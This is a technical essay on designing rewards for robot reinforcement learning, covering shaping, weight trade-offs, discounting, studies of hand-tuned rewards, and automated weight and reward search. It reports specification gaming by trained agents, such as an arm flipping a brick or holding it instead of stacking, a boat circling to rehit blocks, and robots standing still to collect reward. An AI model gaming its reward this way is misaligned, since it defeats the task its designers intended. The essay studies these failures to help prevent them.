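Their table of weights helps explain why a robot might stop in front of a beam instead of trying to cross it. The tracking terms for forward speed and turning rate each have a weight of 2, and the upright term contributes at most 1.1. If the operator commands the robot to walk straight ahead, a robot that has stopped still has the correct turning rate of zero and is still upright, so it collects about 3.1 per step. A robot that walks exactly as commanded collects 5.1. If we ignore the penalties and assume that crossing is quick and that a fall ends all further reward, trying to cross yields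 more reward on average only if it succeeds more than 3.1/5.1 of the time, or about 61%. A policy that has never crossed a beam succeeds far less often than that. The table has no survival bonus, but the turning and upright terms act like one because a robot can keep collecting them by standing still.

A common remedy is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal position. This robot has no odometry to measure how far it has travelled, so the team instead added a "velocity-slack" bonus of 1.5 per step, given only when the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. With the bonus, walking as commanded earns 6.6, and the success rate needed for an attempt to break even drops to about 47%.

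The bonus matters even more for a robot that has to slow down to climb. With a command of 1 m/s and the tracking width of the three-gait example, moving at 0.3 m/s earns only 0.28 per step from speed tracking. The bonus raises that to 1.78. Because the bonus is constant inside the band, the exponential term is still needed to reward closer tracking. The bonus also has no gradient outside the band, so the robot has to reach 30% of the commanded speed by chance during exploration before the bonus has any effect.

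The same problem came back in a later training stage, when the team taught the robot to vault and climb by imitating reference motions. A policy could match the motion reasonably well and still fail to cross the obstacle, so the team added a reward for being near a point just beyond it. The robot can locate this point from its scan of the terrain.

### Bonuses for partial success

Designers are often tempted to reward each stage of a multi-stage task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), an early and well-documented example, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, per attempt. The team compared four rewards, each given at every step while its condition held.

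| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 when the bricks are stacked | no learning |
| The same, plus 0.25 while the brick is off the table | learns to grasp, very slowly |
| The same, plus 0.125 while the fingers are at the brick | grasps sooner, never stacks |
| The same, plus smooth terms for distance to the brick and to the stacking position | learns the full task |

The version in the last row came after several failures. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the code computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, say the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. In their table of rewards, Popov and colleagues state that the brick can be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm is holding it. That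 assumption is reasonable for the brick as a whole but wrong for a point on its underside, which the arm can raise by flipping the brick.

In another failure, the arm picked up the brick and kept holding it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This can happen even when the stacking reward is four times as large. In an invented example with 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. A stacking attempt that succeeds takes 10 steps without reward and then earns 1 per step, or 90 in total, while a failed attempt earns nothing. Trying to stack then has a higher expected reward than holding only if the success rate is above 28%. The arm also learned grasps that earned the grasping reward but left the brick in a position from which it couldn't be stacked.

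Rewarding an event rather than a state can cause a different problem, because the robot can collect more reward by repeating the event. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded hitting green blocks along the track, and the trained boat circled to hit the same blocks over and over. Rewarding only the first hit on each block would stop that, but the policy would then need an input that records which blocks have already been hit. Without it, two situations with identical inputs would have different rewards.

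A bonus for an event can also discourage the event. At each landing, the foot air-time term in Yang and colleagues' reward adds the number of seconds the foot spent in the air minus 0.5. A step of 0.6 seconds adds 0.1, a step of 0.3 seconds subtracts 0.2, and a foot that never leaves the ground adds nothing. Until the robot can take steps longer than 0.5 seconds, this term on its own rewards stepping less than standing still.

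Popov and colleagues also eliminated most of the bonuses by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run, so the arm sometimes began with the brick already in its grip or almost in place. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, all their training runs then produced a reliable policy within a million steps. This method requires a demonstrator or an older controller that can already do the task, but it leaves no partial rewards to exploit.

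### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Extra reward that guides learning, such as a bonus for progress, is called shaping. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic failure. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

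Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simple example of this with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The slides then add a bonus of 3 for every move between positions towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Knox's agent on a grid paced back and forth for its progress reward for the same reason.

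The cure is to charge for moving back exactly what moving forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general form. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state that says roughly how promising it is, and for each move from state s to state s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row of positions, moving forward still gives a reward of 2, but moving back now gives −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before shaping.

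This leaves the best policy unchanged because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted total of the added reward is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a long run with γ below 1, the first part shrinks toward zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including those that are good but not optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that if a shaping reward does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy in some tasks.

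The argument also applies to robots with several objectives. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues extend it to vector rewards in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If the designer shapes each objective with its own potential, every policy's value on that objective changes by the same constant. A policy that dominated another therefore still does, and the Pareto front contains the same policies as before.

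For the Lego arm, a potential of 0.25 for a grasped brick would give a reward once, when the arm picked up the brick, and take it away if the arm dropped it. Holding the brick would add no reward, so the arm would have no ongoing reward to lose. A potential computed from the wrong point on the brick might still lead the arm to flip it at first, but it would reward flipping only once.

Two details are often coded incorrectly. The first is the potential of the final state. When a run really ends, through success or a fall, that state must be given a potential of zero. Otherwise the leftover Φ(s_N) differs between policies and the guarantee no longer holds. Let Φ be minus the distance to a goal 10 metres away, with no discounting. A robot that falls at the start then receives a shaping reward of 10 for its last step, which can look absurd. But a robot that walks to the goal receives the same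 total of 10, spread over its steps, so falling gains no advantage.

The level of the potential also matters. At 10 metres from the goal, with Φ at −10 and γ at 0.99, a robot that stands still receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. If it walks towards the goal at 1 m/s, with 50 steps a second, it receives 0.12. Most of that reward comes from being far from the goal. The best policy is still the same, but a learner that has not yet found the goal has little incentive to move. Adding 10 to the potential everywhere gives 0 for standing and about 0.02 for walking, which makes the benefit of walking much clearer to the learner.

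Ng and colleagues' guarantee means that the best policy under the unshaped reward stays the best after shaping, even if that reward is wrong. The guarantee can't cover regularisers, such as penalties on torque or jerky motion, because they are meant to change which policy is best. If a designer rewrote one as a difference of potentials, it would cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged. Regularisers compete with the task, and how strongly they do so depends on their weights.

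## Setting the weights: what a weighted sum can and cannot express

A weight is a poor guide to a term's importance because it is an exchange rate between the units of different terms. In the three-gait example, λ is the tracking reward that the robot gives up for each unit of effort. Walking earns 0.982 more tracking reward than standing still but takes 100 more units of effort, so their total rewards are equal when 100λ = 0.982. Walking has the higher total if λ is below about 0.0098, and standing still does if λ is above it.

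Hayes and colleagues compare weights to market prices. If the objectives are goods that the owner can buy and sell, the value of an outcome is the sum of each quantity times its price, so a weighted sum is the right formula. Foot slip and body tilt have no market price, so the designer of a walking robot has to choose their weights without one.

A large weight does not affect the ranking if every option scores the same on that objective. Suppose the designer adds a reward for walking straight, with a weight of 100. All three gaits go straight, so each gains 100 per step and the ranking stays the same.

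A small change in a weight can also change the best behaviour abruptly. At λ = 0.005, the effort penalty cancels half of the tracking reward for walking, and at 0.0097 it cancels nearly all of it, yet walking at full speed is still the best of the three gaits. At 0.0099, standing still is best. The jump remains when other speeds are allowed. If moving at speed v takes 75 + 25v units of effort, which fits both the shuffle and the walk, raising λ from 0 to 0.0098 slows the best gait only from 1 to 0.97 m/s. A slightly higher λ makes standing still best, because 75 of the 100 units of effort used at 1 m/s are needed to move at any speed.

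Designers of real systems face the same difficulty. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for a power station's output may not double the output. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe earlier experiments on limiting an agent's side effects. On some problems, finding a safe policy by tuning a single combined reward took much longer than finding one by using separate objectives.

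The right weight can also differ between simulation and hardware. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained robots to copy recorded motions and found that smoothness usually needs a much higher weight on a real robot than in simulation, probably because jerky commands don't harm a simulated motor.

### Side terms that reward staying put

Terms that look harmless one at a time can together make a bad behaviour attractive. Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to step on a sequence of targets, two feet at a time. Their reward included three side terms:

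- a reward for keeping the other two feet on the targets they had already hit
- a penalty for each planted foot that moves more than 2 centimetres in one time step
- a penalty for abrupt changes in the actions.

A robot that stays where it is can earn the maximum reward on all three terms, so the team added another. The robot's legs follow a built-in stepping rhythm, and the policy controls its frequency. The new term rewards the part of the rhythm in which feet swing forward, in proportion to the frequency, so a policy that lets the frequency fall towards zero loses this reward.

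Staying put may not have earned the most reward before this change. A robot that steps well also keeps two feet planted while the other two move, so it could collect the reward for staying as well as the reward for new targets. Walking may already have been the best behaviour, and training may never have found it. A later section discusses this problem.

A similar fault appeared in how targets were chosen. Once the robot could hit targets, a second program selected the ones with the highest expected reward under the trained policy. Used alone, this rule makes the robot step on the spot. Coholich and colleagues added a bonus for targets further in the desired direction. The bonus's weight sets how much expected reward can be given up for progress.

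### Compromises that weights miss

Suppose a robot carries glass vials, and training can produce three policies. Their returns for speed and gentleness are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5.1, 5.1). With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on gentleness, the three policies score

10w, 10(1 − w) and 5.1.

The third policy scores highest only if w is between 0.49 and 0.51. At 0.4 the robot is gentle but uselessly slow, and at 0.6 it is fast but breaks the vials, so a designer who tries these two values could easily conclude that no compromise exists. If the compromise were (7, 7), any w from 0.3 to 0.7 would select it. The range widens as the compromise moves further beyond the straight line between the two extremes.

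The range is centred on 0.5 only because both objectives use the same scale. Measuring speed in units a tenth the size changes the returns to (100, 0), (0, 10) and (51, 5.1). The compromise now wins for w between about 0.088 and 0.094, and the fast robot wins with equal weights.

If the compromise instead scores (4, 4), no weights select it. Its weighted sum is always 4, while one of the extremes has a weighted sum of at least 5 whatever w is. Yet neither extreme dominates it, since each is worse on one objective. The compromise lies in a dent in the Pareto front, between the origin and the line joining the extremes.

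The same is true of the shuffle in the three-gait example. It earns more than standing still only if λ is below 0.0007, and more than walking only if λ is above 0.046, so no λ makes it the best of the three. Few people would want the shuffle, but no λ would make a useful compromise with the same scores the best option either.

### Mixing the extremes at random

The vial robot could also toss a coin before each run to choose between the fast policy and the gentle one. Its average return would be (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Once the designer allows randomness, the compromise in the dent is no longer on the Pareto front.

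Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for stationary stochastic policies, which choose each action at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The set of expected returns that these policies can achieve is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon and a single discount factor below 1.

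Lu and colleagues give two proofs, one of which rests on an older result about how often a policy takes each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Its return on objective i is

Σ x(s, a) r_i(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The counts have to be consistent with how the robot moves between states. For every state s,

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

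where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ under action a′, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. These equations are linear, so if two sets of counts satisfy them, their average does too. Any consistent set of counts also belongs to some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). (In states the robot never reaches, any action will do.) A single policy can therefore achieve the average of any two policies' returns.

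Therefore, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) separately proves this for stochastic policies. Lu and colleagues present the result as correcting a belief that had lasted more than a decade, and they cite Hayes and colleagues among those who held it.

In practice, the correction helps less than it seems to. With the vial robot's two extremes, (5, 5) is optimal only at exactly w = 0.5, where both extremes and every other mixture of them also score 5, so the weighted sum doesn't favor the even mixture. At w = 0.501, only the fast policy is optimal. Lu and colleagues point out that nearly all weights select a deterministic policy at a corner of the set, and that a designer can't numerically set the weight to exactly one of the exceptions.

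They suggest adding a small bonus for randomness, which rounds off the corners. Take a robot that chooses the fast policy with probability p, and add the entropy of this choice, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), to its score. The best p is then

1 / (1 + exp(−10(2w − 1))),

which is 0.5 at w = 0.5, 0.73 at 0.55 and 0.88 at 0.6. The trade-off now slides as the weight changes. The bonus also distorts the problem, and when Lu and colleagues made it too large on a simulated hopping robot, performance fell.

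Robots don't meet all the conditions of the proof. Their joint angles and torques vary continuously, and a neural network of limited size can't represent every policy. Robots also often can't sense everything that matters, such as floor friction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats a policy's returns in several versions of an environment as separate objectives. The returns of stationary policies may then not form a convex set, although the returns of policies that use their whole history always do. A robot trained under many levels of friction is in a similar situation.

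Alegre and colleagues, whose policy takes the weights as an input, state that Pareto fronts in continuous robot control are typically convex, citing earlier work rather than testing this themselves. They then define the front as the set of returns that are optimal for some weights, which excludes any compromise in a dent. Convexity is a reasonable working assumption because a robot that can vary its speed and posture smoothly has many intermediate behaviours. Still, a designer who can't find a compromise with any weights should consider that there may be a dent.

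### Average outcomes and single runs

The coin toss gives the vial robot an average of (5, 5), but no single run scores that. Half the deliveries arrive broken, and the other half arrive too late to be useful. An owner would probably prefer a robot that scores (4, 4) on every run.

Suppose the owner judges a delivery by its worse aspect, so that their utility, the value they place on an outcome, is the lower of the two numbers. If a policy's outcomes vary, we can evaluate it by taking the utility of the average outcome, which Hayes and colleagues call the scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion. We can also average the utilities of the individual runs, which they call expected scalarised returns (ESR).

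| Policy | Average outcome | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always gentle | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Always the compromise | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The right criterion depends on who bears the consequences. The first suits someone who pays the electricity bill for a fleet of robots, because they care about average energy use and a few wasteful runs don't matter if others make up for them. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the second with medical treatment, where each patient lives with one outcome and would probably object to doctors choosing medicines at random.

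People may want a robot to choose at random when its objectives belong to different people. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that deterministic policies may not be enough to maximise a fairness measure applied to average returns. For example, if a robot must choose which of two hospital wards to serve first each morning, choosing at random treats them roughly equally over a month.

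The convexity proof concerns average returns, so it answers the objection about missed compromises only for owners who care about averages. A weighted sum can't express the difference between caring about averages and caring about individual runs. Weighting each run's returns and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the returns and then weighting them, so both criteria rank policies identically.

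Policies with the same average return can still behave differently. The coin toss picks a policy once per run, whereas the stationary policy in Lu and colleagues' proof picks an action at every step. Suppose a robot acts 50 times a second, γ is 0.99, and a robot that stands still stays in the same state. To match the return of a coin toss between walking and standing, the stationary policy starts walking with a probability of 1/101 at each step. It stands for two seconds on average and then walks for the rest of the run. If the task is to cover 10 metres in 15 seconds at 1 m/s, the coin toss succeeds in half the runs and the stationary policy in about 92%. Their discounted returns are equal only because discounting makes the first two seconds count for so much.

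### The discount factor as an exchange rate

Papers usually list the discount factor among the settings of the training algorithm, but it also sets a trade-off. Suppose a robot can gain 1 now by lunging forward, at the price of a stumble that loses 2 a hundred steps later. The lunge adds

1 − 2γ¹⁰⁰

to its return. At γ = 0.99, the later loss counts for 0.73, so the lunge is worthwhile. At 0.999 it counts for 1.81, and the robot does better to hold back. The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.993.

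Changing the control rate also shifts this trade-off. If a team doubles the rate from 50 to 100 actions a second and keeps γ at 0.99, a stumble two seconds away is 200 steps away instead of 100, so it counts for 13% of its size instead of 37%.

Some consequences come so late that no sensible weight can offset the discount. Suppose hard use of a motor makes it overheat a minute later. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty of a trillion for overheating would count for less than 0.1 when the robot chooses its action. The designer can raise γ, which tends to make learning slower and noisier, or penalise something that happens sooner, such as high torque. To set the weight on torque, the designer then has to guess how much damage the torque will do later.

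Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, give different time scales as a reason not to combine objectives at all. In animals, pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. A designer could give each objective its own discount factor, and *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the problem this way. However, the paper's guarantee that stationary random policies are enough to reach the Pareto front holds only when all the discount factors are equal.

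### Is a single number enough?

*Scalar reward is not enough* is a reply to *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, which they define as one number per time step. They write about intelligence in general, but the dispute bears directly on how to specify a robot's reward.

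The best evidence for their side is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. By learning what wins games, AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence and influence against territory, without anyone setting an exchange rate between them. Similarly, smoothness and low torque may matter only because they keep a robot working for longer. If a reward could measure years of useful work, the robot would learn how much smoothness is worth during training.

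Silver and colleagues add that where objectives really are separate, a single reward can still represent weighted combinations of them, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and it can also come from people's feedback. They prefer a general method to one designed for problems with several objectives, because a solution to a specialised problem doesn't usually carry over to others. Vamplew and colleagues recall that Richard Sutton, one of Silver's three co-authors, was blunter after a talk they gave in 2015, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

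Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. Adding up a vector's entries also loses information. In the journal version of their paper, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) imagine a self-driving car trained on a weighted sum of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If the price of fuel rises, the car has to learn a new policy from a new reward. A car that had learned about each objective separately could switch immediately to a policy that suits the new price.

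They also object that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Lu and colleagues' later proof removes much of this objection for average returns, but it still applies if the owner wants the robot to act deterministically or cares about the result of each run, not only the average.

Another objection is that a single number cannot represent strict priorities, such as an owner's view that no amount of speed can make up for a fall. This is true when outcomes vary continuously, because under any finite penalty for falling, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough increase in the risk of a fall. If there is only a short, fixed list of possible outcomes, a large enough penalty ranks them correctly.

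However, a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Suppose the owner wants the robot to go as far as possible in each run without exceeding an energy budget. The designer can withhold the reward until the run ends and then score the whole run. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that this works in principle, but they list three drawbacks. The reward is sparse, so learning is slow. The policy needs the energy used so far as an input, because that affects what the robot should do next. Training can maximise only the average utility of single runs, so an owner who cares about the utility of the average result over many runs can't use this method.

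The evidence from biology is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues note that a region at the front of the brain seems to represent the value of food and drink on a common scale, with relative weights that change with hunger and thirst. But a single reward can also depend on the state of the body, so changing weights do not rule one out.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's own proposal also reduces the objectives to a single number. The agent learns a separate return for each objective, then combines them with a utility function to choose what to do. The practical disagreement is therefore about when to combine the objectives and whether to keep the separate values afterwards. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley admit that keeping them generally takes more computation, that the extra computation grows with the number of objectives, and that the algorithms are less mature.

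AlphaZero's designers wanted only for it to win at Go, and a computer can score a win exactly at the end of every game. Robot designers can't train on the full outcome they want, because no simulator can reproduce a robot's whole working life, including wear and repairs, thousands of times. They train on substitutes such as torque and smoothness instead, and have to work out for themselves how to weight these against each other.

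## Searching for weights by hand, by optimiser and by language model

Designers usually find weights by trial and error. They train a policy with a first guess at the weights, watch the robot walk, check how much each term contributed to the reward, change a weight or two and train again. If the robot drags its feet, they raise the penalty on foot slip. If it then stands still, they lower the penalty. They stop when the behaviour looks right or time runs out.

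This loop tests only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of weights. Trying every combination of three values for each of the 14 weights in Yang and colleagues' reward would take 3¹⁴ (about 4.8 million) training runs, or 182 years on one computer at 20 minutes per run. Designers therefore rely on intuition about which weight to change, and experiments suggest that this intuition is poor even with only four numbers to set.

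### Trial and error under test

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The team then studied the practice in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square.

This board has food in one corner, water in another and some walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

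| State | The task metric as a reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward function that works well with one set of training settings also works well with another. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, which estimates the return of every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by the agents' total hunger-free time during training, then changed a setting and ranked them again.

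The rankings barely agreed. The rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the better of two randomly picked rewards at 0.99 was also the better one at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward produced about 6 hunger-free steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8, averaged over 1,000 further runs.

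The team also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The results from PPO and A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm, had the highest correlation, at 0.25. The correlation for every other pair was 0.13 or lower.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that a reward beats some alternative under the settings used to tune it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of settings. Other factors also lower the correlations. The score counts hunger-free time during training, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour slowly ranks low. Ten runs per reward leave some noise. The discount factor partly defines the task, since at 0.5 a meal ten steps away counts for only 0.1% of its value. The comparisons between learning rates and between algorithms are therefore better evidence of overfitting than those between discount factors.

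### Thirty people and four numbers

In the second experiment, 30 people had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All were students except one postdoctoral researcher, and seven were undergraduates, though Booth and colleagues call them experts. Each had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course covering it in depth. They received $40, and the ten whose agents did best got another $10.

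Every available algorithm could learn from the task metric itself, but 97% of the participants used a reward that included extra guidance. They tried about four rewards each. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 16 (53%) did not encode the task for every placement of food and water, although the instructions asked for this. The team tested each submitted reward by computing its best policy and checking whether that policy avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the metric did. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

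Most participants made the mistake of scoring each state by how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm adds up the scores over time. The participant whose reward is in the table above reasoned, plausibly, that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than eating.

Now suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller board. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns

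9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten, it averages 0.17, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

Most participants (83%) scored states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent linger at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

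Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their reward to their algorithm or settings. That figure is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. The team retrained each person's rewards with standard versions of three algorithms and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier reward beat it by at least 4 hunger-free steps per episode under any of the three. Some of these differences could be luck, because the test compared each final choice with several earlier rewards under three algorithms, but others are far too large for that. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 hunger-free steps per episode with one of the algorithms and submitted one that gave 0.2.

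The gridworld was small enough for the team to compute the best policy for each reward almost exactly, which nobody can do for a walking robot. The 53% figure therefore reflects misspecified rewards alone, not failures to find the best policy.

The percentages don't transfer to robot design. Robot designers work for weeks rather than an hour, watch videos and start from weights that have worked on other machines. Some of those weights can also vary widely and still work, like the collision penalties that differed by a factor of a thousand between two robots that both walked. But a robot's reward has many more terms, and its task metric is rarely so clear. The reasoning error is more likely to carry over, since the Lego arm that kept holding its brick and the humanoid that halted before a beam were both collecting a small reward repeatedly.

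Overfitted rewards also make it hard to compare algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward for its new training method, then removes one component of the method and finds that the robot does worse. The component may be useful, or the robot may do worse only because the reward was tuned with that component in place. Booth and colleagues suggest defining one reward to state the problem and another for training, which designers may tune for each algorithm.

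### Handing the weights to an optimiser

If a designer has a success test, a program can choose the weights. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, present a method called MORSE that needs two things from the designer: the reward terms and a pass-or-fail test for a whole run. The algorithm then runs one search inside another. The inner search trains a policy on the weighted reward, and the outer search changes the weights so that the policy passes the test more often. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and w for the weights, the problem is to

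choose w to maximise J(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) is the θ that maximises G(θ, w).

Here J is the success measured by the test, and G is the weighted return. (MORSE can also let the weights vary with the robot's state.)

The obvious way to run the outer search is to train a new policy for every w, which is what people do by hand. MORSE instead estimates how the trained policy would shift if the weights changed slightly. A fully trained policy is at a maximum of G, where the slope of G with respect to θ is zero. For the slope to stay at zero as w changes, θ* has to move at the rate

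dθ*/dw = −(∂²G/∂θ²)⁻¹ × ∂²G/∂θ∂w.

A robot that chooses only its speed v and receives a reward of v − λv²/2 does best at a speed of 1/λ, which is 0.5 m/s when λ is 2. The reward's second derivative with respect to v is −λ, and its mixed derivative with respect to v and λ is −v, so the formula gives a change in speed of −v/λ, or −0.25, per unit of λ. If the test favours speeds near 1 m/s, the outer search lowers λ. For a neural network, the counterpart of −λ is an enormous matrix, and Xie and colleagues approximate its inverse with the first few terms of a series.

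This calculation doesn't indicate which way to change the weights when small changes leave the test result the same. In the three-gait example, the robot stands still and fails the test at λ = 0.019, 0.02 and 0.021. The slope of success at 0.02 is therefore zero and the outer search stops, even though walking becomes the best gait once λ falls to about 0.01.

MORSE deals with this by sometimes jumping to new weights.

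1. The algorithm checks whether the success rate has stopped improving.
2. If it has, the algorithm jumps with a probability of one minus the success rate. At 20% success, it jumps four times in five, and at 100% it never does.
3. To choose where to jump, it draws many random sets of weights and favours those least like the ones it has already tried.
4. It then resets the policy, which would otherwise keep the habits it learned under the old weights.

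MORSE uses two small neural networks to judge how unfamiliar a set of reward weights is. The first is random and never changes. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the reward weights tried so far, so its errors tend to be large for reward weights unlike those.

One test without robots used 30 artificial functions in place of success rates. MORSE averaged 0.87 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.66 for following the slope alone. Jumping to random weights when progress stalled already reached 0.84, so most of the gain came from jumping at those times. Jumping at fixed intervals, even when the current weights were good, reached only 0.50, which was worse than not jumping at all.

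The hardest robot task used nine reward terms for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot: two for following the commanded velocity, one for foot air time and six penalties. Over eight random seeds, MORSE achieved success rates similar to those from weights experts had tuned by hand, and it did better than following the slope alone. Each run took under 90 minutes on one consumer graphics card. MORSE could therefore save people days of tuning, but the result doesn't show that it finds better weights than they do.

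The success test also depended on the expert weights, because the team set its limits on abrupt movement by training a policy with those weights and measuring its actions. A designer working on a new robot would have no such policy, so they would have to choose the limits some other way. The test checked only survival, tracking error and the change between successive actions. A robot could do as well on it as the experts' robot and still tilt, strain its motors or barely lift its feet, which the expert weights were partly meant to prevent.

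Xie and colleagues recommend letting the policy settle before judging a set of weights, because an algorithm that changes weights often discards good ones before the policy has learned to use them. They also suggest searching in a fairly uniform simulation, then training the final policy from scratch in a more varied one. On a simulated quadcopter, policies trained with eight sets of weights found this way still performed about as well as those trained with the expert weights when the team varied its mass and starting position. The team did not run any of these policies on hardware.

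### Language models that write the reward

MORSE can only reweight terms that somebody has already written. A language model can write the terms too, since a reward function is a short piece of code. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, established this approach.

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment.
2. It writes several complete reward functions.
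3. A training algorithm trains a policy on each.
4. A separate fitness function, the search's measure of success, scores the policies.
5. The model reads the scores and a record of how each reward term changed during training, then writes an improved set of rewards.
6. The cycle repeats, and the best reward wins.

Using GPT-4, Eureka produced better rewards than human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. These tasks came with fitness functions, so Eureka automated the writing of rewards but not the decision about what counts as success. The same fitness functions guided the search and scored the comparison, which gave Eureka an advantage if the experts had other qualities in mind, such as smooth motion.

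### Writing terms first, then weights

A language model that rewrites the whole reward each time can break a good term while trying to fix a bad weight. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a short student abstract that used language models from 2024, handles terms and weights separately. The language model writes one term for each of the user's requirements, and a second prompt checks and corrects each term on its own. One round of correction per term was enough.

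The model then calculates how large each term typically gets and proposes five sets of weights that bring the terms to a similar scale. Once training with all five sets is finished, it uses a summary of the results to choose which weights to raise, lower or fine-tune.

On a simulated task in which mobile units balance service against energy use, the team deliberately set the energy weight 500 times too high. The search averaged 5.2 rounds to meet the user's requirements with GPT-4o and 8.6 with a smaller model, over five runs each. A version that rewrote whole reward functions, as Eureka does, made small, erratic changes and needed far more rounds.

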